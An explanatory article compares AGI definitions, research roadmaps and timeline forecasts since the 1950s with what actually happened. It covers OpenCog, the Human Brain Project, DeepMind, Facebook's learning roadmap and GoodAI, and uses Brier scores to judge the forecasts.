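# AGI Roadmaps and Timeline Forecasts Since the 2010s, Compared With What Happened

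## What an AGI forecast claims and how it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, unlike a program that can only play chess or translate text. Since about 2009, researchers, companies and forecasters have regularly published plans for building one and predictions of when it will happen. Many put it about ten years away, and some of those dates have now passed.

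The term "AGI" is older than most forecasts of when it will arrive. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. In a Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalls that he had a field of study in mind. People online soon began to ask when AGI would arrive, and answering that required a definition, which he had not given.

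The forecasts often use a few terms from machine learning. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units with adjustable connections, called parameters. Training adjusts these connections to improve the network's outputs. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and most general-purpose AI systems of the 2020s start from one. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and the training procedure makes the ones that score well more likely. Scaling means improving a system with more computation, data and parameters while changing the design very little. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by using tools, such as a web browser, and acting on the results.

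### Three definitions with different bars

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed in 2005 to judge machines by employment. He argued that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted this as its working goal. Nilsson first wrote that programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, then asked only for the capability, whether or not anyone had actually automated those jobs, partly because many present jobs will vanish anyway. Both versions appear in *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), along with a suggestion to list important jobs and give the machine a vocational exam for each. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist and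 computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, which a machine without hands could not do.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems must do better than people, not just match them, and work largely on their own. The Charter gives no date for AGI and doesn't specify whether to measure work by wages, hours or number of occupations, which affects how much a job such as roofing counts.

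In Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg defines "minimal AGI" as a machine that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He sets the bar there because a lower one would admit machines that fail at things we expect of nearly everybody, and a much higher one would exclude many people we credit with general intelligence. He would test for it in two stages. The machine first takes a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team with full access to the machine's internals gets a month or two to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and it cannot. If the team finds none, Legg would call the machine AGI for practical purposes. He reserves "full AGI" for a machine that covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new physics.

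The three definitions can't be ranked from easy to hard. Legg's covers only cognitive ability, so a machine could meet it without being able to do physical work such as roofing. But within cognitive ability his test allows no gaps, while Nilsson and OpenAI both say "most". A system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail Legg's test because it miscounts the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. Legg, who gives minimal AGI even odds by 2028, often finds that people whose dates differ from his are using "AGI" to mean something else, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

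Surveys of researchers mostly avoid the term AGI and ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has several definitions of its own. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a precise one. Muehlhauser's HLMI can do 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, at least as well as the median worker in each, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of these numbers changes the forecast date. He complained that forecasters rarely specify them, but forecasts that do are easy to score. Muehlhauser also confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, and on his own definition he was right. Two months after the ten years ended, Legg still expected that robots would not replace plumbers for some time.

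### Forecasts, targets and plans that need money

A forecast states what its author believes will happen, or how likely it is to happen by some date. In 1959, for example, the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989.

A target is something somebody intends to achieve. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. A team can sincerely hold such a goal while thinking it unlikely to succeed, so a missed target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a wrong forecast.

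A plan conditional on funding has the form "given this much money for this many years, we will build that". Its date is tested only if the money comes. If it does and the machine still isn't built, the plan has failed. McCarthy once gave the requirements as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins needed first, and the time as five to 500 years; Muehlhauser found the remark in a 1977 article. In practice these kinds of statement overlap. Anyone raising money for a plan has a reason to present its target as a forecast.

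### The four checks

A claim about AGI can be checked on its date, milestones, route and calibration, and it can do well on one and badly on another. The date is right if the event happened by the stated time, on the author's own definition. The milestones are right if the intermediate abilities the author named appeared. The route is right if progress came from the method the author expected. If the author gave probabilities, they are well calibrated if, for example, things given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.

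Chess shows that these questions can have very different answers for the same forecast. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The milestone was met thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Researchers had cared about chess because it looked like a route to the rest of intelligence. Simon and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have got to the core of human intellect, and as late as 1976 I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would put ultra-intelligent machines within reach. But as Adams and colleagues point out, Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Meeting the milestone did not open the route people had expected. Simon's calibration can't be checked because he attached no probability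 to the prediction.

### What a missed date proves

Suppose one person promises AGI by the end of 2028, and another gives 2028 as a median date, meaning the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. If 2028 ends without AGI, the first person was wrong, but the second had given that outcome a 50% chance.

The Brier score, which came from weather forecasting, quantifies the difference. One subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and squares the result. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81 and a 30% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09. If it happened, they score 0.01 and 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, which is why the passing of a median date is little evidence for or against a forecast. A flat promise, if read as 100%, scores 1 when the event does not happen.

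The squaring also removes the incentive to exaggerate. Someone who really believes the probability is *q* but announces *p* should expect to pay

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who privately believes 30% and announces 90% expects to lose 0.57 instead of 0.21.

In 2015, Muehlhauser singled out a survey that asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The survey defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The year 2024 has passed without such a machine, but this barely counts against the group, because a 10% forecast of something that did not happen has a squared error of only 0.01.

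Medians can still be tested. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the chance that ten unrelated events all fail to happen by their median dates is about one in a thousand. But AGI forecasts all concern the same event, so a hundred of them amount to one trial and can't show whether anyone is calibrated. Testing calibration requires forecasts of smaller things that have already come due. Another warning sign is a predicted date that keeps receding. Muehlhauser judged by eye, from a chart of published predictions, that the median had slipped by about one year per calendar year, always staying ten to fifty years ahead. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to answer in that range because they see no clear path to anything sooner and feel overconfident predicting anything later.

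### Memorable forecasts and moving definitions

People remember spectacular forecasts, so the remembered ones are a poor sample. People who think thinking machines are ten years away also have more reason to write about the subject than people who think they are a long way off. Even a deliberate search can produce a skewed sample. Muehlhauser found that of the 65 individual predictions in the best-known collection, 18 came from one close-knit circle of 1990s futurists and 23 from a single interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, who supply most of the famous quotations.

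People also change the definition of AGI after the fact, making it harder or easier to meet. They made it harder after computers mastered chess. MIRI's essay similarly says that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign that AGI had arrived, but Google built one with the help of very detailed maps. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objected that the definition had become easier when Legg wrote that AGI meant beating typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. He considered this a subtle redefinition and a much easier target than the one the two had publicly discussed the year before.

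The most unusual case is a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. From 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, so the definition of AGI had large financial consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. The public definition was the one in OpenAI's Charter. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, an independent expert panel was to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026, the companies made their payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. A day earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had restated the company's purpose in *Our principles* (Altman,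 2026), which still names AGI as the mission but does not define it. Because definitions can change in this way, a forecast can be scored fairly only against the definition its author was using when they made it.

### The forecasts of the 1950s to the 1970s

The usual argument for ignoring all such dates is that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines since the 1950s and have always been wrong. In 2016 Muehlhauser checked this claim against the histories and, where he could, the original sources. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and some of it was as bad as its reputation. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin improving themselves explosively in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence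 would be "substantially solved".

Other famous examples are less clear-cut than they first appear. In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky a prediction that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied ever having said it, and the article contained plain errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant anything like HLMI. That seems a little generous, since Simon was talking there about who would do each job more cheaply, which leaves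 his claim about what machines would be able to do unchanged.

The optimism seems to have been less widespread than the quotations suggest. Most early publications in the field contain no predictions about how fast it would progress. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce of Bell Labs argued the point with McCarthy and Minsky at a panel in 1961 and left unconvinced. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965 that Muehlhauser, who had expected to dislike it, found largely correct. The only survey from the period, conducted in 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. The 27% is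 a large share to have been wrong about the next twenty years, but nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected a longer wait. The survey took place at the end of the boom, and respondents do not seem to have given confidence levels, so it can't establish what the field believed in 1960.

Muehlhauser calls his own study incomplete and unsystematic, and acknowledges that he has the benefit of hindsight. He thinks he might well have believed Simon and Minsky if he had done fewer than fifteen hours of reading at the time, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than forty. He finds few experts discussing human-level machines as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's rules for one narrow job. The collection holds only three individual predictions of human-level AI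 published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. For all three, they extrapolated computing power to an estimate of what the brain can do.

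## Roadmaps that designed the machine in advance: OpenCog and the Human Brain Project

Moravec and Waltz predicted AGI from computing power without specifying what program the computers would run. Ben Goertzel, the mathematician who edited the first book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, and his team instead designed a complete mind, listed the parts they still had to build and set a date for each. In 2011 OpenCog, the open-source project whose foundation Goertzel chairs, had a roadmap running to 2023, with "Full-On Human Level AGI" due between 2019 and 2021.

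The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013, also began with a design for the finished machine. It aimed to simulate the human brain for neuroscience and medicine, not to build AGI as such, although people often cite it as an AGI project.

### Modules around a shared memory

OpenCog's design, CogPrime, centres on a knowledge store called the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. A link can join any number of nodes, not just two as in an ordinary network, and can also point to other links. This lets the store hold statements about other statements, such as "the player believes the ball is behind the wall". Nodes and links can also carry numbers, such as how likely a statement is to be true. Programs search the store by matching patterns. For example, the query "*x* is on the blue block" returns everything that fits *x*.

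Several modules work on this store. One of them, PLN (short for Probabilistic Logic Networks), draws conclusions from uncertain statements. Suppose that 90% of the things in a box are blocks and 80% of blocks are wooden. To estimate the chance that something in the box is wooden, PLN must also allow for the 10% that aren't blocks. If blocks make up 20% of all objects, and 30% of all objects are wooden, the wooden share among everything else is (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.175. The estimate is then

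0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.175 ≈ 0.74.

This assumes that we learn nothing more about what a thing is made of from knowing that it is in the box. Each such step is easy, but a large store allows an enormous number of them, and most lead nowhere useful.

A second module, MOSES, learns small programs by a kind of evolution, varying the candidates and keeping those that score well. Another, ECAN, determines which parts of the store get attention at any moment. The design also includes modules for language, vision and emotion.

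Goertzel did not expect any module to be enough alone, and hoped for what he calls cognitive synergy. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), when a brain gets stuck on a problem, it moves the problem from one kind of memory to another, where a different way of learning can take over. OpenCog was meant to do the same. For instance, MOSES would analyze records of PLN's past reasoning to learn which steps had been useful, and PLN would use the result to choose its next steps. ECAN would keep PLN away from irrelevant parts of the store.

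In 2011 the team had yet to build much of this. According to OpenCog's *Roadmap*, a detailed plan for 2011 and 2012 on the project's wiki, the project's virtual characters did not yet learn their behaviour through MOSES, but through a simpler method that makes small changes and keeps any improvement. The team scheduled the integration of MOSES with PLN for the final release of 2012. So when it forecast a date for human-level AGI, it had not yet built one of the main connections that were supposed to make the modules work together as one system. OpenCog's *CogPrime Overview* states that the developers could not know how far the design would take them, but thought it plausible that it would reach human-level intelligence "once fully implemented, tuned and tested".

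### The six stages

The wiki plan was specific for the first two years. In July 2011, a game character was to learn about a world of blocks from a human player, in time for a conference at Google. By March 2012, a character was to play hide-and-seek, building its own hiding places between rounds. Version 1.0 was due on 31 December 2012. After that, the twelve-year roadmap was less specific.

| Stage | What OpenCog promised | What OpenCog delivered | Whether another system did it |
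|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12: virtual agent | A "toddler-level" game character that learns, converses in simple English and recognises objects in video; version 1.0 | Prototype characters and separate modules, but no general toddler-level agent | Largely: Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, a language-model agent, converses and learns in game worlds (2025) |
| 2013–14: integrated proto-AGI | Agents that share what they learn; robot control in the laboratory; question answering over a very large knowledge store; version 2.0 | A partial implementation, with little testing of the whole | In separate systems: IBM's Watson answered quiz questions from a large text store (2011); Google's RT-2 used a language model to control a robot (2023) |
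| 2015–16: advanced learning and reasoning | Language learned from people in virtual worlds; reasoning across research papers and data; humanoid robots outside the laboratory; first trials in theorem-proving | Research in some of these areas, but no system that combined them | Partly: systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (2025) |
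| 2017–18: "AGI experts" | An artificial scientist running a small biology laboratory; a household robot; a virtual assistant | None of the three as described | Scientist and robot partly (2023 and 2025); assistant largely, with the chatbots and agents that followed ChatGPT (2022) |
| 2019–21: human-level AGI | The three experts merged into one mind, which then learns to program and improves parts of itself | No AGI; a near-total rebuild of the software began around 2020 | Programming yes: Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the language models it ran on (2025). Human level: disputed |
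| 2021–23: self-improvement | Further improvement of its own code; trial self-improvement loops in closed environments | A description of the new system, still under construction in October 2023 | Partly, under human direction (since 2025) |

The best evidence on the early stages comes from Goertzel himself. In July 2014, six months before the "complete, integrated" mind was due, Goertzel and Yu (2014) published another roadmap, *From here to AGI*. It starts from a situation in which complex architectures aimed at AGI "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested". This described the field in general, but OpenCog was one of those architectures, and the description hardly fits a project that had finished two of its six stages.

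Other people reached some of the milestones, such as hide-and-seek, by very different methods. OpenCog's developers chose the game because it seemed to require modelling what other players know, and they planned to tune PLN and the emotion module to do this. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play a similar game by reinforcement learning. After many millions of rounds the hiders were barricading themselves in with boxes, though nobody had designed a module for modelling other players' knowledge. Unlike the character OpenCog planned, the agents couldn't hold a conversation. Their building behaviour was close to what the 2012 plan called for, but reinforcement learning had played little part in that plan.

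The stage for 2017 and 2018 is harder to judge, because narrow systems can look like successes. The artificial scientist had to design its own molecular biology experiments, run the equipment, analyse the results and describe them in English. A robot called Adam was already proposing and running experiments on yeast genes in 2009, but it could do nothing else. Coscientist came closer in 2023, using the language model GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments on laboratory equipment, but only for short, well-defined tasks. The household robot is at a similar point. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms it had not seen before, with frequent mistakes.

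Some of the goals were so vague that very little work might satisfy them. For 2015 and 2016, the team listed "initial experimentation" with laboratory equipment and with theorem-proving. The human-level stage consists mainly of merging the three experts and teaching the result to program, and it includes no test of whether the merged system has reached human level. Goertzel and Yu wanted several applications at once because they thought that developing a single architecture for games, robots, genomics and mathematics together would stop it from becoming narrow.

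Early in 2024, Goertzel told the podcaster Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that it might be possible to make 80% to 95% of human jobs obsolete without AGI, because most paid work repeats what somebody has done before. This surprised him, because he had expected such a broad economic effect to require AGI. A system that could do that many jobs would probably count as AGI under Nilsson's or OpenAI's definition, but Goertzel reserves the term for a machine that can also imagine and learn wholly new things.

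### Money, staff and the design

OpenCog attached two main caveats to its roadmap. The schedule might slip because the funding came from several sources, each with its own goals, and the dates depended on the design being "at least approximately correct".

Money was a constraint. The Hong Kong government co-funded a project to make emotional characters for game developers, and a related company wanted better analysis of genetic data, so staff had to serve those purposes while working on AGI. Goertzel also had other work. *Goertzel CV May 2021* lists him as chief scientist of the investment company Aidyia from 2011 to 2015 and of Hanson Robotics, maker of the talking robot Sophia, from 2014 to 2019.

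But the team knew about its sponsors and its staff shortage when it chose the dates. It had already put off some tasks until 2013 for lack of staff, and wrote that extra funding could bring them forward, which implies that the published dates did not assume extra money. The wiki plan is clearer evidence, because the developers believed that they could reach most of the 2011 and 2012 milestones with the funding they already had, and that only some of those in vision and language depended on a new fundraising drive. A shortage of money is therefore a better excuse for the missing vision system than for the missing link between MOSES and PLN. It's a stronger excuse for the later stages if the project's income fell below what the team had assumed, but the roadmap gives no budget to check this against.

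Between 1997 and 2001, Goertzel's company Webmind worked on a forerunner of the same system, at times with more than 40 researchers and developers, but it did not produce AGI either. Goertzel blames the computers of the time. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that a larger staff alone was not enough.

The caveat that the design had to be roughly right is harder to judge. OpenCog may have missed the 2021 date because the design was wrong or because the team misjudged the work. The schedule was wrong either way, but the theory of how a mind works behind it remains unproven, because OpenCog never completed CogPrime and nobody has tested whether the finished system would think. This does little to excuse the forecast, since a dated plan had to estimate how hard the system would be to build.

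OpenCog's developers attribute its problems to engineering. Goertzel and colleagues name scalability and ease of use as the main limits. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog to Torch, a software library for neural networks, but the combination was inefficient. OpenCog was much slower than modern neural-network software, especially on graphics processors, the chips on which neural networks were improving fastest. By about 2020 several developers wanted to rebuild OpenCog almost from scratch, which led to OpenCog Hyperon.

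Hyperon is the fourth system in Goertzel's line. Webmind consisted of many independent agents spread over a network. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, kept knowledge in one store that its modules took turns working on, and OpenCog grew out of Novamente's code in 2008. Goertzel recalls wondering as early as the 1990s whether his programs failed for lack of scale or because of "some fundamental problem with the approach". That question is still open because none of the four systems has run at a scale that would settle it.

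### Ten years, if we really try

The 2011 roadmap was one of several forecasts in which Goertzel gave a date. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit that he had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now said seven years were left. The ten-year forecast applied only if "we really tried". He recalls giving other talks in that period titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try".

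In 2014 Goertzel and Yu estimated "a decade or less", while acknowledging that it is hard to estimate time for such a complex project. In 2018 Goertzel again estimated under ten years. In 2024 he told Koetsier that a machine with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day" was three to eight years away. Later that year he told TechRadar, in *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad*, that he expected human-level AGI in three to five years. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he kept to 2029, the date the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed decades earlier, but said it might be 2027 or 2032.

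| When he said it | The wait he gave | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ten years, if we really try | 2016 |
| 2009 | Seven years, on the same condition | 2016 |
| 2011 | OpenCog's roadmap | 2019–2021 |
| 2014 | A decade or less | By 2024 |
| 2018 | Under ten years | Before 2028 |
| Early 2024 | Three to eight years | 2027–2032 |
| Late 2024 | Three to five years | 2027–2029 |
| 2026 | About three years | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 |

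Between 2006 and 2018, the latest date Goertzel allowed moved about twelve years later, the pattern that Muehlhauser treated as a warning sign. Since 2024 that date has stayed roughly the same, so the wait has shortened. His forecasts are only loosely comparable, because the 2006 talk was about a "singularity", a period of runaway technological change, and the roadmap never defined human level. The standard he described to Koetsier is also well above Legg's minimal AGI. Even so, the forecast dates up to 2024 have passed, and Goertzel doesn't claim that any system has met his definition. Goertzel (2026) wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* that "we're not there yet" as of January 2026.

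Goertzel defends his early dates by saying that they depended on people trying to build AGI. "The species certainly didn't," he told Shapira, until ChatGPT persuaded governments and large companies that AGI was worth pursuing. Shapira granted that a greater effort might have saved some years, but asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to reach AGI in 2029. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already reflected investors' habit of putting in serious money only after a technology has been shown to work.

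That answer explains Kurzweil's date but weakens Goertzel's own. If investors reliably wait for proof, a forecaster in 2006 could have allowed for it. Because Goertzel didn't, "ten years if we really try" was closer to an appeal for funds than a forecast, and it can't be scored as a forecast because he never specified how much trying would be enough. Companies now spend enormous sums on AGI, but mostly on language models, where the progress has come, so the condition no longer tests his design. If human-level AGI does arrive in 2029, Goertzel will have been right about the date he now gives, but OpenCog will be vindicated only if systems built on its principles get there.

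### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel still thinks his approach will be needed. He told Koetsier that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, might make up about 20% of an eventual AGI. He objects that language models on their own reason unreliably over many steps, recombine old material more than they create, and stop learning once their makers freeze them for use. Hyperon is supposed to supply logic, evolutionary learning and continuous learning, and use a language model as a source of knowledge. Goertzel accepts that companies already attach memory stores and program-checking tools to their language models, but thinks these additions don't go far enough.

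The new system keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are part of the Atomspace, so a program can inspect and rewrite other programs, or itself, as it would any other knowledge. The developers want this because a system that improves its own reasoning must be able to reason about how it works. Goertzel had once concluded that serious AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because he had seen people realize after thirty years that they had spent their careers on the language. He thinks this case is different because the team already knows which programs it wants to write.

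By 2026 Hyperon was a working research platform at an early stage. Robotics and Automation News reported that Goertzel's SingularityNET Foundation and its partners unveiled "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1" at the Web Summit in Lisbon in late 2025. The ASI Alliance's announcement quoted him as claiming extremely fast and scalable versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, while admitting that work remained. If he is right about the speed, the rebuild has fixed the fault that held back the older system. But faster infrastructure doesn't by itself meet the roadmap's milestones, which were about what a mind built on it could do. One of Goertzel's predictions for 2026 was an assistant with long-term memory that understands its user's goals and acts on them, which is close to what OpenCog had planned for 2017 and 2018.

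### The Human Brain Project

Lack of money is a much weaker explanation for the Human Brain Project. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. Since 2005 he had led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was building a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat brain.

Unlike Goertzel, Markram did not need a theory of how thinking works. His team measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of real neurons, sorted them into types and worked out rules for how the types connect, which they used to fill gaps in the measurements. A supercomputer then solved the equations for all the neurons together. They planned to extend this from a tiny piece of rat cortex to a whole rat brain and finally to a human one, assuming that a sufficiently faithful copy of the parts would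 reproduce the behaviour of the whole.

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Work began that October. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott, and several hundred more signed later. They objected to how the project was run and to its narrow focus, after its leaders had dropped cognitive neuroscience from the core programme. Many also thought researchers knew far too little about the brain to simulate all of it. A mediation committee largely agreed with the criticisms in 2015. The project dissolved the three-person executive committee that Markram had led, and its new leaders shifted the emphasis towards shared tools and data.

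Markram's ten years ended in 2019 without a simulated human brain, and there was still none when the project closed in September 2023. Blue Brain's main published result, from 2015, was a model of about 31,000 rat neurons with some 37 million connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. In 2013 a Japanese and German team had simulated 1.73 billion neurons, but the neurons were highly simplified and connected at random, and the supercomputer took 40 minutes to reproduce one second of activity. A faithful copy would also need a map of the brain's actual wiring, and researchers did not publish a complete map even for an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, until 2024.

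The project spent about €600 million, some 60% of the original plan, so its leaders could fairly say it was never fully funded. It still produced useful results: a detailed atlas of the human brain, a set of online research tools called EBRAINS, computers with chips modelled on neurons, and personalised brain models that doctors have been testing as an aid to epilepsy surgery. Few of these depended on simulating an entire brain. Markram's missed date for simulating a brain is evidence about how hard brains are to copy. It is little evidence about when someone might reach human-level competence by another route, since a machine can match people at a task without working as their brains do.

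## Plans built on machine learning, and the route that progress took

OpenCog's developers and Henry Markram specified their machines' internal workings in advance, whereas other plans of the 2010s mainly specified how a machine would learn and left most of its abilities to training. The best known of these came from DeepMind, Facebook's AI laboratory, the Prague company GoodAI and OpenAI. The four organizations were right that learning would matter more than hand-built design, but none of their plans laid out the steps that led to today's general-purpose systems.

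### DeepMind's twenty years

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to TIME's 2024 profile *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis had a 20-year plan ending in AGI, which puts AGI in 2030. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), he recalled the business plan he took to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." The investors were confused. Both accounts came long after the founding and neither gives dated milestones, so only the end date and the route can be checked.

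DeepMind's route was reinforcement learning in games. Hassabis liked games because they have a clear measure of success and a program can play them as many times as necessary. DeepMind combined reinforcement learning with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and could find patterns in raw input. DeepMind first tested this combination on the video game Pong. The program received about 20,000 pixels from the screen and no information about where the ball was. For months it lost every game 21–0, while the company used up its couple of million dollars and Hassabis wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

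The same approach led to AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. DeepMind then turned to biology, and work on step two was well under way before anyone had finished step one. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 known protein structures to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and published predictions for some 200 million proteins.

Hassabis thought in 2024 that the plan was on track, though he expected that AGI would need further breakthroughs. Fortune (2023) had quoted him as saying it might be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", which is compatible with 2030 but also with 2033. It is too early to judge the date, but DeepMind was half right about the route. Its game-playing programs learned largely by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. The 2016 version of AlphaGo first studied many human games, but its successor,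 AlphaGo Zero, learned Go from scratch. The most general systems of the 2020s started from human text instead. Other researchers at Google produced the key network design, and OpenAI did the most to show the effects of scaling it up. Reinforcement learning became central again only around 2024, as a late stage in training models that had already learned from text.

### Schools for machines

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, proposed training a machine in a simulated world before connecting it to human users and the internet. The machine, called the Learner, would exchange text with a scripted Teacher, which would set tasks and give rewards of 1 or −1. It would also act in the simulated world by sending commands such as "I move", as in a text adventure game. The Learner would start by repeating characters, then learn what each command does. Next,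 the Teacher would name sequences of commands. For example, moving and looking until an apple appears would be called "find an apple". A Learner that had mastered such skills should be able to fetch one apple and two bananas without further training.

The three researchers, then at Facebook, knew that simulated worlds had a bad reputation. Programs from the 1970s that worked in a world of toy blocks had failed to scale up because people had to write in all their knowledge by hand. Mikolov and colleagues still wanted a simple world, because they thought the methods of 2015 could not store a skill and reuse it as part of a new one. They also thought large datasets hid this weakness, since a program with enough examples can do well by memorizing. So they proposed to score a Learner on how many new tasks it managed in a fixed time.

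They expected the solution to be a network that grows as it learns, with a long-term memory for skills as well as facts. They also considered a network of fixed size and "immensely large capacity", but doubted that the right structure would emerge in it. Five years later, GPT-3 was this kind of network. The order of learning was also the reverse of what they had planned. In their roadmap, the Learner gets to ordinary text late, and they mention learning word meanings from large amounts of it as a side benefit. Language models train on text first, and on instructions and rewards afterwards. It is surprising that Mikolov missed this, since he was already well known for training neural networks to predict words.

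They were much better at describing the finished machine. In their example, a man tells an assistant that his elderly mother needs an hour of exercise a day. The assistant finds her a 15-minute yoga video, and when she mentions going out for groceries, it suggests a shop that is a 45-minute walk there and back. Language-model agents with web access can now do this kind of thing. The researchers also expected such machines to automate programming through instructions in ordinary language, which is largely how people use coding agents. Their only estimate of when machines would compete with humans was "years, if not decades", which is too vague to score.

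GoodAI had a similar plan with a more ambitious target date. Its founder, the video game designer Marek Rosa, put in $10 million of his own money. Radio Prague's *GoodAI’s Marek Rosa Part 1* reported that he launched the company publicly in July 2015 with a roadmap for reaching its goals "within as little as 10 years". Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) set out the stages in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*. The machine would begin with a few built-in abilities, chiefly the ability to build new skills on old ones. It would learn simple general skills from a teacher's error signals, then language, reasoning and exploration, and finally reach human level. Rosa and Feyereisl warned that a machine taught this way might get stuck with the methods its teachers thought of first, just as a child who has learned to walk to the airport may never discover that flying would be faster.

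In 2017 GoodAI publicly tested the central idea in its General AI Challenge, which used a modified copy of an environment that Facebook had built along the lines of the 2015 roadmap. More than 500 people registered and submitted 13 entries, eight of them working agents, according to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*. The agents had to complete a series of small tasks, using earlier skills to learn later ones faster. None of them finished the series. Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, announced that there was no winner and that four finalists would share $7,000. The contest showed that gradual learning, which GoodAI had wanted as a starting ability, was itself an unsolved research problem, although a few months' work by outside volunteers can't show that the idea was wrong.

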